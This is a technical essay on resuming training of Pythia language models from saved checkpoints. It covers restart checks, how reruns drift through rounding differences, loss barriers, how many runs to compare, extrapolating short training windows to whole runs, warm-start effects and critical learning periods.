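Gupta and colleagues provide the best evidence that raising the learning rate is disruptive in itself. They took the finished 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose rate had fallen to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and raised it again to 1.5, 3 or 6 × 10⁻⁴ while training on SlimPajama. The loss on the Pile rose at first, and rose more with higher peaks. It rose in much the same way when they raised the rate while training on the Pile again, so the rise did not depend on new text. After 50 billion tokens of this further training on the Pile, or about 24,000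 Pythia steps, the loss had not fully recovered.

This drawback was acceptable for their purpose, because by the end of the long run on SlimPajama, the models whose learning rate was raised and then decayed had learned the new data better than one kept at a constant rate. The constant-rate model was ahead for the first 100 billion tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues later confirmed on both SlimPajama and German text that higher peak rates led to more learning from the new data and more forgetting of the old.

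A resumed run of a few hundred steps would include the disruption but not the long recovery. If the learning rate has to change at a fork point, the control rerun needs the same change. Even then, the result comes from a model that was disturbed while learning and may not respond to new text as the original would have.

### Testing the restart on unchanged data

A loss that continues smoothly on the original batches is a good first sign, but many faults also leave the loss smooth. A restarted warm-up does so because the weights barely move. An empty optimiser state may not cause a visible spike either at a late fork point, where the learning rate is low.

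Other checks are more sensitive and take no more effort. Before the first step, the researcher can print the next batch and compare it with the output of EleutherAI's tool for reconstructing Pythia's batches. The tokens should match exactly. The learning rate in the training log should also match the one saved with the checkpoint.

A single update is enough to check whether the optimiser state was restored. After a reset, nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, as derived above, whereas with a restored state most weights should move much less. If the average size of the change divided by the learning rate is very close to 1, the program probably did not use the saved averages.

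Skipped updates can also be found in the log. Pythia was trained in half precision, in which a gradient is occasionally too large to represent. The program then discards the update and moves on to the next batch. A few skipped updates make no difference over 143,000 steps, but a single one in a ten-step window could remove a tenth of the intervention.

A stricter test is to train to the next published checkpoint and compare the weights. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, but a researcher can also train from step 256 to step 512, which tests the loader, batch size, optimiser and warm-up schedule together. Running this test on a small model first takes little compute. The checkpoint that the actual experiment resumes from still needs its own checks, since its files may have different faults.

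Even this comparison needs enough steps to be informative. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* restarted the 70-million-parameter model from step 0 on both the correct and the wrong version of the Pile. After eight steps, both runs were a Euclidean distance of 0.06 from the published weights. After 32 steps, the distance was 0.41 with the correct version and 0.44 with the wrong one, and after 128 steps it was 3.89 and 5.06. The learning rate is close to zero at the start of the warm-up, so the data could make little difference in the first few steps. An eight-step test would have missed the wrong dataset, but printing the first batch would have revealed it immediately.

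## How closely an unchanged rerun follows the original

A control rerun that passes all these tests will still usually end with different weights from the original run, because the two runs round their sums differently. The differences start tiny, and how much they grow seems to depend mostly on how early in training the rerun forks from the original.

### Why rounding differs between runs

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In half precision, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, so

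(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

Each step of Pythia's training sums the gradient over about two million tokens. Each GPU splits its share into thousands of parts, adds them in parallel and combines the results in an order that depends on the chip and the software. The number of GPUs and accumulation steps determines how the program groups the partial sums. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model originally trained on 64 GPUs, each of which processed its 16 sequences at once, so any rerun with gradient accumulation groups the sums differently.

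The compiler, which translates the training code into instructions for the chip, also affects how closely a rerun matches the original. A chip can calculate a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once or with two that round twice, and which option the compiler uses depends on the hardware (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026).

Some programs don't fix the order of addition even on a single machine. Attention is the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In the usual fast code for it, thousands of small processors add their results to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order depends on timing. This is one way identical runs on the same hardware can produce different results, as they did when Nadkarni and colleagues repeated stretches of OLMo 2's training.

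### Drift in two Pythia models

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* has the most detailed public measurements of this drift for Pythia. Each rerun started from the published weights at step 0, which removes any difference in initialisation. The post then compares the rerun's weights θ with the published weights θ′ in two ways:

L2 distance = √( Σ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² )

cosine similarity = Σ θᵢθ′ᵢ / ( √(Σ θᵢ²) · √(Σ θ′ᵢ²) )

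L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. Cosine similarity ignores their overall size and compares only their direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation. For the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, the results were:

| Step | Cosine, correct data | L2, correct data | Cosine, wrong data | L2, wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.99987 | 3.9 | 0.99978 | 5.1 |
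| 512 | 0.990 | 38 | 0.987 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 0.933 | 113 | 0.922 | 122 |

On the correct data, the angle between the rerun and the original grew increasingly fast, from about 1° at step 128 to 21° at step 1,000. Some of this acceleration comes from the warm-up, when the learning rate rose from 9% to 70% of its peak, making the updates larger.

By step 1,000, the rerun on the correct data was almost as far from the published weights as the rerun on the wrong data. Rounding may not account for all of that distance, because the rerun on the correct data may not have followed the original order. Another test in the post used the same data with the sequences in a different order, and its distance at step 128 was 3.93, compared with 3.89 for the first rerun. At most one of those orders can be the original. Either reordering the data made hardly any more difference than rounding by step 128, or neither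 run followed the original order, in which case the table overstates how far a faithful rerun drifts.

The cosine figures also need a baseline. The post compares the two oldest 2.8-billion-parameter models, which EleutherAI trained on different versions of the Pile. They evidently started from the same random weights, and their similarity was 0.993 at step 1,000 but only 0.476 at step 16,000. Two models can therefore have a similarity of 0.99 early in training mostly because neither has moved far from a shared starting point.

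For the later 2.8-billion-parameter "deduplicated" model, the post tries several ways of dividing up the same batch of 1,024 sequences. These are the distances on the standard Pile, which that model most likely trained on:

| GPUs | Sequences per GPU at a time | Accumulation steps | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40s | 8 | 8 | 2.36 |
| 8 A100s | 16 | 8 | 2.69 |
| 8 A40s | 8 | 16 | 2.72 |
| 8 A40s | 4 | 32 | 3.75 |

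The post concludes that gradient accumulation matters most. The original run used none, and the reruns with less of it came closer to the published weights. But the first three columns always multiply to 1,024, so no rerun changes accumulation alone. Halving the accumulation steps from 16 to 8 reduced the distance from 2.72 to 2.36 when the number of GPUs doubled, but only to 2.69 when each GPU was given twice as many sequences instead. The number of GPUs may therefore matter as well, and a researcher who wants a close rerun should copy as much of the original layout as the budget allows.

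Other changes made almost no difference to the distance from the published weights. It was 3.00 on both A40s and A100s in a test on the deduplicated Pile, 3.01 with either of two versions of the attention code, and 2.72 or 2.73 depending on the version of PyTorch. These changes may still have affected the weights, because two reruns can be equally far from the published weights and differ from each other. The A40 and A100 belong to the same generation of Nvidia chips, so a newer GPU might give a different result.

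### Training that repeats exactly

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives the same result, down to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. The deterministic mode in most machine-learning software offers only determinism.

*DASH* (2026) reports that determinism is becoming common in industry. Forcing additions into a fixed order can cut the speed of attention by up to 37.9%, but the paper proposes schedules that make the slower half of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast as existing deterministic code. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. A deterministic system is of little help to outside researchers unless the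 developer also publishes the training data.

Donaghy and colleagues built a public model whose training anyone can repeat exactly. Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. Its software adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip, and its data loader produces the same batches regardless of the number of GPUs. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarting from an earlier checkpoint and repeating some steps. The developers validated each restart by checking that hashes from the repeated steps matched those from the first attempt. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if a single bit does. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

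This makes Open-1B unusually well suited to resumed runs, but training it is slow. On the original 48 GPUs, training took about five times as long as with ordinary PyTorch code, and the gap is wider on a small machine. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight H100s, a 300-step window would take more than nine hours, versus 82 minutes for a conventional version of the same model. To limit the slowdown, they did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than the conventional version's.

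### When a small difference grows

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced a way to study this in 2020. They trained two copies of a checkpoint with different random data orders and tested whether the finished networks had reached the same solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, calls this a forked-run experiment.

The usual test is the *loss barrier*. It blends the two sets of weights in varying proportions and checks whether any blend does worse than the two networks themselves:

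barrier = max over α of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

Here ℓ is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose both networks have a loss of 3. If every blend also has a loss of 3 or less, there is no barrier, and researchers usually treat the networks as two versions of one solution. If the half-and-half blend has a loss of 7, the barrier is at least 4 and the networks are in separate low-loss regions, called basins.

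Frankle and colleagues found that copies forked very early ended up in separate basins, while copies forked later shared one. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this result as showing that standard image models reach the stable phase, in which forked copies share a basin, early in training.

Kwok and colleagues adapted this design in their butterfly-effect experiments to measure how large a disturbance has to be to make a rerun diverge from the original. They changed the weights either by adding random noise or by moving them in the direction of the gradient on a fresh batch, which is close to taking one extra training step on different data.

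Most of the experiments used a small image classifier trained for 25,000 steps. Changing a single weight by much less than ordinary hardware noise sent copies of the network to separate solutions. The same disturbances produced far smaller barriers when made about 125 steps (0.5%) into training. Halfway through, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the network's initial weights still had an effect. A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network made training more stable, and using Adam instead of plain gradient descent made it less stable, but no setting tested removed the early sensitivity.

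If Pythia's most sensitive period were also the first 0.5% of training, it would last roughly 700 steps. The reruns from step 0 pass through all of it, whereas an experiment forked at step 71,000 would start long afterwards. But most of this evidence comes from small image models, and a percentage of training may not be the right way to measure this period in a language model.

The results for language models were mixed. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT on five language tasks, using checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, the fully pretrained model had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on maths problems. Within each fine-tuning run, early disturbances still had a larger effect than late ones.

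These results count less against resumed pretraining because they come from fine-tuning, which starts a new task with a new optimiser and learning-rate schedule, whereas step 71,001 of a pretraining run continues what came before. They do show that a more mature language model isn't always harder to disturb.

Speck and Shepard (2026) tested this more directly in *Learned, Then Lost*. They pretrained 32 copies of a small GPT-2 model using eight random seeds. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one of the 256 sequences in a batch in some of them. Training after that was deterministic and used the same data. By the end, replacing that one sequence had moved the weights 44% as far as changing the random seed would have. However, the barrier was only 3% as high as the barrier between seeds, and loss on new text did not detectably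 differ.

The edit came 2% of the way through training, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, so this was a fairly demanding test. As with the image models, the networks stayed in one basin. Anyone looking only at the distance between the weights would have wrongly concluded that the edit had transformed the model.

### Different weights, similar scores

Distance is misleading partly because many different sets of weights make the same predictions. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier height rose together in their image models but had little or no relation in the fine-tuned language models.

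A low barrier doesn't guarantee identical behaviour either. The barrier depends on average loss, and two networks with the same average loss can answer individual questions differently. The important variation for a resumed run is therefore in φ, the score the experiment is meant to measure, and some scores vary much more than others.

EleutherAI's PolyPythias runs show how large the gap can be between averages and individual answers. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Agreement on individual answers was much lower, as measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

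κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ (agreement corrected for chance) between seeds settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of the questions by chance. A κ of 0.5 would then mean that two models with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

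Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. A random pick of three of the ten runs has a 53% chance of including at least one of these two. Anyone who forks from a single public run can't tell from that run alone whether it is typical.

A little randomness seems to be enough to produce most of this variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss across five small models was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five models are too few to distinguish these figures, but removing one source of randomness clearly didn't halve the variation.

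Reusing the same seed may not bring a full rerun much closer to the original. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that 1-billion-parameter models pretrained again from the same seed were only slightly more alike in their fine-grained behaviour (average correlation 0.844) than models with different seeds (0.814). A control rerun over a few hundred steps late in training should stay much closer to the original than a full rerun does, because it begins with nearly everything the original had learned and has little time to drift. The researcher still has to measure how close it stays on a particular score.

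### How many runs to compare

Suppose that repeated runs of an experiment have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is well within the range that Nadkarni and colleagues saw in their OLMo 2 reruns. A researcher makes three changed runs and three controls. For the difference between the two averages to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test, it has to exceed

t · s · √(2/n) = 2.776 × 2 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.5 points

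where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs of each kind, and t is the critical value, which is large here because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. More runs help in two ways, by steadying the averages and by lowering t:

| Runs of each kind | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 points |
| 3 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |

Even these figures are optimistic for planning, because an experiment with three runs of each kind would miss a true effect of exactly 4.5 points about half the time. The effect would need to be about 6 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result from three runs of each kind therefore does not rule out a fairly large effect.

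Control reruns are a good use of extra compute because every intervention over the same window can share them. With nine controls and three changed runs, the threshold falls from 4.5 to 3.0 points. Testing five interventions this way takes 24 runs, compared with 30 if each intervention had its own three controls.

Comparing runs that share a seed also reduces the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short stage of training on artificial bracket sequences improved 3-billion-parameter models. Across three seeds, the ordinary models' average scores ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, while the gain from the extra stage within each seed ranged only from 1.7 to 1.9 points. Researchers could do the same with PolyPythias by forking several seeds at the same step and comparing each changed run with the control from its own seed. This would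 also test whether the effect depends on one particular original run.

Even with pairing, the effect of the extra stage on a grammar test in the same experiment ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported either a small harm or a small benefit.

Repeated controls may also understate the noise in the changed runs. The controls differ from one another only through rounding, but an edit disturbs training much more. Replacing a single sequence in Speck and Shepard's experiment changed the batch's gradient by more than 2% of its size. Some of the resulting change in the score could be unrelated to the new text's content, particularly when the fork point is early. The irrelevant edits needed on an exactly reproducible machine are therefore useful on any machine, provided they are about the same size as the real edit and in the same places.

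## When a short window can stand for a whole run

Repeating runs can give a precise estimate of a change's effect over a short window, but how well that estimate predicts the effect over a whole run depends largely on how quickly the effect builds up during training and how quickly it fades. A model with a single weight illustrates this.

### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented, and real networks are far more complicated. Suppose plain gradient descent, without Adam's averages, trains both a changed run and its control. Let w be the difference between the two runs in the value of one weight. At every step, the edited text pushes w away from zero with a constant force d. The rest of the training data pull it back, and the pull grows with the distance, as h · w. The constant h is the curvature of the loss, which is high in a steep-sided valley and low on nearly flat ground.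 With a learning rate of r, each step gives

w(t+1) = w(t) + r · [d − h · w(t)]

and if w starts at zero, the shift after k steps is

w(k) = (d/h) · [1 − (1 − rh)^k]

The weight approaches d/h, where the push and the pull balance. It covers about 63% of the distance in the first 1/(rh) steps, so a larger rh makes it approach faster. The table compares a 500-step window with a 143,000-step run, the length of Pythia's training run.

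| Direction | rh | Window shift ÷ whole-run shift, same push | Window shift ÷ whole-run shift, same total dose | Share of window shift left after 1,700 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.01 | 99% | 284 times | practically 0 |
| Intermediate | 0.0001 | 4.9% | 14 times | 84% |
| Nearly flat | 0.00001 | 0.7% | 1.9 times | 98% |

"Same push" means that edited documents make up the same share of each batch in both runs. In the steep direction, a 500-step window gives almost the right answer. In the nearly flat direction, it captures less than a hundredth of the whole-run effect, which would be easy to miss in the noise.

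A window with the same share of edited text as the full run contains only 1/286 as many edited documents. Packing them more densely to match the full run's count makes the push 286 times stronger, so the window overstates the whole-run effect in every direction, most of all in the steep one. For example, if the full run had one edited document per batch, the window would need 286 per batch, or 28% of a Pythia batch.

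The last column shows what happens if both runs then continue on the original data for 1,700 steps. In the steep direction, a test at the end of the concentrated window would find an effect 284 times too large, and a test 1,700 steps later would find none. The model quickly forgets what it learned quickly in the window, because the same rh governs both. In a full run, the edited documents keep arriving until the end, so even an effect that is quickly forgotten is still present when training finishes.

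If a window starts halfway through the run, 71,000 steps remain after it. If the researcher concentrated the dose in that window and then trained to the end, the effect would be about 1% of the whole-run effect in the intermediate direction and 92% in the nearly flat one. In a perfectly flat direction, nothing pulls the weight back, so equal doses have equal effects whenever they arrive. It therefore makes sense to match the share of edited text when an effect builds up and fades within the window, and the total amount when it barely fades over the rest of the run. For effects in between, neither choice gives the right answer.

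Continuing both runs on clean data can show which case applies. If 84% of the difference survives 1,700 steps, the formula gives an rh of about 0.0001. This estimate is rough because a test score usually depends on many directions, some of which fade much faster than others. The learning rate also falls over most runs, so the model both learns and forgets more slowly in a late window than in an early one.

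In the MultiBERTs experiment described earlier, 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns produced about 70% of the full-run reduction in bias. If a single value of rh explained this, it would be about 0.000024, and a 500-step window would have produced only 1.2% of the full-run reduction. Some of the bias probably disappears faster than this value implies, so 1.2% may be too low, but the 50,000-step result is still weak evidence that 500 steps can stand for a whole run.

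Short windows can also rank interventions in the wrong order. Suppose one edit pushes ten times as hard as another, but the stronger edit acts in the steep direction and the weaker one acts in the nearly flat direction. After 500 steps, the stronger edit has moved its weight twice as far as the weaker edit has, but by 143,000 steps the weaker edit has moved its weight 76 times as far as the stronger one.

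*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) found a similar effect when a program tunes the learning rate by looking a few steps ahead. The program lowers the rate too soon because doing so reduces the loss quickly, even though it slows later progress. In a quadratic problem like the one above, this bias appears only when the gradients are noisy and the curvature differs between directions. The paper points out that most neural network training has both properties, and it found the same fast learning-rate decay and poor long-run results in real networks.

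### The same calculation in a real network

A network has as many directions as it has weights. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature along each of them. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into segments and treat the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps at learning rate η, a direction with curvature σ responds to a constant push in proportion to

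(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

and keeps a share e^(−ηKσ) of whatever shift it had at the start of the segment. These are the formulas from the illustration, with an exponential in place of the repeated multiplication. Multiplying the shares for all later segments gives an estimate of how much of an early effect reaches the final model.

Their method needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments), and it predicted the result of retraining without certain groups of examples better than existing methods did. The largest model they tested had 120 million parameters. In principle, a researcher could use public checkpoints in the same way to estimate how much of a window effect would last, but the approximations would have to hold over a much longer run.

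Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, avoid the segments and follow a single example through the steps after it. If the example z appears at step s, removing it there changes the final loss on some test text by approximately

η(s) · ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ · [ (I − η(s+1)H(s+1)) · … · (I − η(T−1)H(T−1)) ] · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient on the example at step s, ∇ℓ(test) is the gradient on the test text at the end of training, and I is the identity matrix. Each bracketed factor is the matrix version of 1 − rh, the share of the shift that remains after one step.

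When they applied this to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile, the first batches had a large influence on the final model. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising steadily towards the end. The illustration accounts for the late rise, since the effects of late batches have had less time to fade, but not for the early peak, because it assumes a constant push and constant curvature. In the real run, gradients were very large at first and then shrank quickly, so the first batches moved the weights a long way and later ones did less to undo that movement.

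One experiment tested when batch selection matters by training the model on carefully selected batches during only part of the run. Selecting batches in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting them throughout. Selecting them only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit. A window in the middle of the run could not reveal this early contribution.

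The influence scores have two weaknesses as a guide to resumed runs. Wang and colleagues divided them by the learning rate, so where the rate decays, late batches matter less than the curves show. Their formula also uses plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam, and they tested it against retraining only on a small image classifier.

### What has to hold

The formulas suggest when it is reasonable to go from a window effect to a whole-run effect, after allowing for dose and fading.

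The change has to be small, because all these calculations assume that the effect is proportional to the amount of edited text and that the edits don't change the curvature of the loss. These assumptions may nearly hold with one edited sequence in a batch of 1,024, but probably not with 286. Rerunning the window with half as many edited sequences per batch tests this directly. If the effect doesn't roughly halve, there is little basis for extrapolating to the much lower concentration of a full run.

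A short window can stand for a whole run only if the effects of separate documents also add up. Wang and colleagues show that an early document about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar documents follow, because the model would have learned the same things from them anyway. Thousands of copies of a fact in a full run may therefore have much less than a thousand times the effect of one copy. Thresholds cause the opposite problem, making a short window understate the effect of a full run. The probability a model gives a new answer may rise steadily, but its accuracy stays at zero until that answer ranks first, then suddenly jumps. Probability is a safer measure for a short window because it captures the earlier progress.

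The fork point should come after the unstable early phase described in the previous section. Even then, the model's response may depend on what it is learning at the time. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) finds that one example's influence on another can peak sharply, or change from helpful to harmful, as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. The paper shows this in a toy model that learned a hierarchy of categories, and finds that influence between tokens in language models also changed at known stages of development. If an effect changes sign partway through training, a window at one fork point could show the opposite of the effect over the whole run. Repeating the experiment at two or three fork points would catch some of these cases.

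Finally, earlier training must not already have fixed the behaviour. A window can only measure changes that are still possible, so if the data fixed the behaviour before the fork, the measured effect will be close to zero however much those data mattered. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from outside language modelling.

### The warm-start gap

Influence functions are an older way to predict the effect of removing a training example without retraining. For one example z out of N, the usual formula is

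θ(without z) ≈ θ + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example at the end of training. This is d/h again, a push divided by a curvature. The formula uses only the finished model and takes no account of when the example appeared. It works well for simple models such as logistic regression, but in neural networks it often disagrees with the result of actually retraining.

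Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the disagreement. One large part of it was what they call the *warm-start gap*, the difference between retraining from existing weights and retraining from random ones. They trained each network on its full dataset for K epochs, or passes through the data, and then picked 20 random examples. For each example, they made two further networks:

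- The cold-start network trained without the example from the beginning, for 1.5 K epochs.
- The warm-start network took the finished weights and trained without the example for another 0.5 K epochs.

Both networks had the same total amount of training. The cold start also reused the original random weights and, for the first K epochs, the original batch order, so a different random seed can't explain the gap. The gap is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. The scale of the outputs varies between models, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

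| Model | Data | Warm-start gap | Effect of training longer | Error from assuming a linear response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network | FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 2.97 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-20 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4.43 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer Transformer | Penn Treebank (text) | 57.9 | 61.7 | 5.0 |

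Logistic regression has no gap because it has only one best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. A neural network usually has many solutions that fit the data equally well, and gradient descent tends to find one near where it started. In the small Transformer, the only language model in the study, the gap was more than ten times the error from assuming a linear response. A change can therefore be small enough for the linear formulas to work and still have a different effect when training starts from scratch.

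A control rerun accounts for the effect of training longer. Bae, Ng and colleagues tried essentially this. They retrained from the finished weights once with the example and once without it, then took the difference. On four datasets, this raised the correlation with the influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. But a control can't remove the warm-start gap, because it starts from the same trained weights as the changed run.

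Influence estimates agreed best with a third kind of retraining, which added a penalty for moving the network's weights or its other predictions far from their starting values. Across five image networks, the estimates' correlations with the results of this retraining ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. For quadratic losses, stopping after a few steps has much the same effect as such a penalty, so a short resumed run is likely to resemble the penalised retraining more than retraining from scratch.

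The table doesn't measure the error in a typical resumed run, because the warm-start network had already trained on the deleted example many times, whereas a resumed pretraining run can change text that the model has not yet seen. The gap may also include a good deal of run-to-run divergence, since leaving out one example from the start can send a network to another solution. And the distance between outputs doesn't show whether the two methods would give different results for a bias score or a planted fact. The study does give a reason to be more careful with large interventions, because the warm-start gap in a small image classifier grew as the researchers removed a larger share of the data.

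### When a head start hurts

The path from old weights can also lead to a worse model. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on a random half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then on all of it. They compared these with classifiers that had the full dataset from the start. Both kinds fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started ones usually did worse on new images:

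| Model, trained with Adam | Dataset | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The two halves came from the same source, so a change in the kind of data can't explain the loss. A few epochs on the first half were enough to cause some of it. With other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started models matched those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Shrinking all the old weights towards zero and adding a little noise before continuing did help, but a resumed run that did this could no longer be called a continuation of the original.

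These models trained on the same half of the data up to hundreds of times, while a language model usually trains on most of its text once or twice. Ash and Adams also used no learning-rate schedule. They write that their findings don't contradict the well-known benefits of unsupervised pretraining.

The learning rate may account for much of the damage. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate closed the gap for networks first trained on a small subset of the data. Ibrahim and colleagues got a similar result with language models on a much larger scale. While training on a new dataset, they raised and lowered the learning rate again and mixed in some of the old text (5% when the new data was English, 25% when it was German). The resulting models matched models trained from scratch on both datasets together in final loss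 and average benchmark scores. This held at 405 million parameters, and at 10 billion for the English data.

So a language model trained from a warm start isn't necessarily worse. But these runs had a second full learning-rate cycle and hundreds of billions of new tokens in which to adapt, and a run of a few hundred steps at the original learning rate has neither. Models with matching average scores can also still differ in particular behaviours.

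### Critical learning periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) give the clearest examples of behaviour fixed before a fork in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They borrowed the idea from biology, where a cataract in infancy can cause permanently poor vision even if a surgeon later removes it. They trained an image classifier on blurred images, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted more than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high.

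They then blurred the images for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, with little or none when it began much later. Someone who tested blur only in a late window and then trained on sharp images to the end would conclude that blur does no lasting harm, which is badly wrong for early blur.

Their explanation is that a network settles early on which layers it relies on most. Blur removes fine detail, so the network comes to rely on its later layers, which combine features across the whole image. If training switches to sharp images soon enough, the network starts to use its middle layers more, but after a long period of blur they stay underdeveloped. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network learned to ignore detail when trained on blurred images and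 learned nothing from noise.

The effect also appeared with Adam and with a constant learning rate, and *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports it in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. But it depended on the kind of change. When Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down or shuffled the labels, the networks recovered quickly once the data returned to normal. It isn't obvious which changes to text would behave like blur and which like upside-down images.

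The closest test in language models found no critical period. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) trained models from scratch on the same total amount of two languages, either mixed from the start or one after the other. Models that started the second language late learned it at least as well as the others, but they forgot much of the first. The human pattern appeared only when the researchers added a penalty for changing weights that were important for the first language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) found no clear critical period in models trained on speech either.

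Forgetting therefore seems to be a more common problem for resumed runs than a permanent loss of the ability to learn something after early training. But these experiments tested how models learn a second language, which is new material, and didn't test whether later text can undo behavior learned early in training. They also used far less text than a modern pretraining run.

Language models seem to become slightly worse at learning new things over very long runs. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time, and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. The larger models improved at first because knowing other languages helped, but all of them eventually got worse. The decline began later in larger models. It also appeared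 in the three small models they trained on a constant mixture of the languages.

Their fitted curve puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion non-embedding parameters. By the same curve, the decline would begin within Pythia's 300-billion-token run only for models below roughly 115 million parameters. The changes were small, within a couple of per cent for the larger models, and these runs kept the learning rate constant within each language after a warm-up. So for most Pythia sizes, a lost ability to learn is unlikely to make the result from a late fork misleading. In the smallest models it might, and comparing an early fork with a late one at the same learning rate would help show whether it does.

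## Editing the documents a model would have seen next

The most direct way to find out what a model learned from a document is to return to a checkpoint from just before the model trained on it, remove or rewrite the document, and resume training. Biderman and colleagues did this at the very end of pretraining, and Nadkarni and colleagues near the beginning.

### Feminine pronouns at the end of Pythia's training

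Biderman and colleagues resumed training four of the deduplicated Pythia models from 21 billion tokens before the end, which is 7% of the run or about 10,000 steps. The models had 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text and otherwise kept the text and its order the same. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried making this change over the last 21% of training.

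Both windows ran to the end of training, so the results describe finished models, with no later training in which the effect could fade. Two conditions made a large effect less likely. The learning rate was about a tenth of its peak when the shorter window began, and the models had already seen these documents with the original pronouns, because both windows fall in the second pass through the deduplicated Pile.

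Two tests measured bias. The first, a modified version of WinoBias, gives the model a sentence about two occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and has it choose "him" or "her" to replace one of them. A score of 1 means the model always prefers the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The second, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences, and its score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

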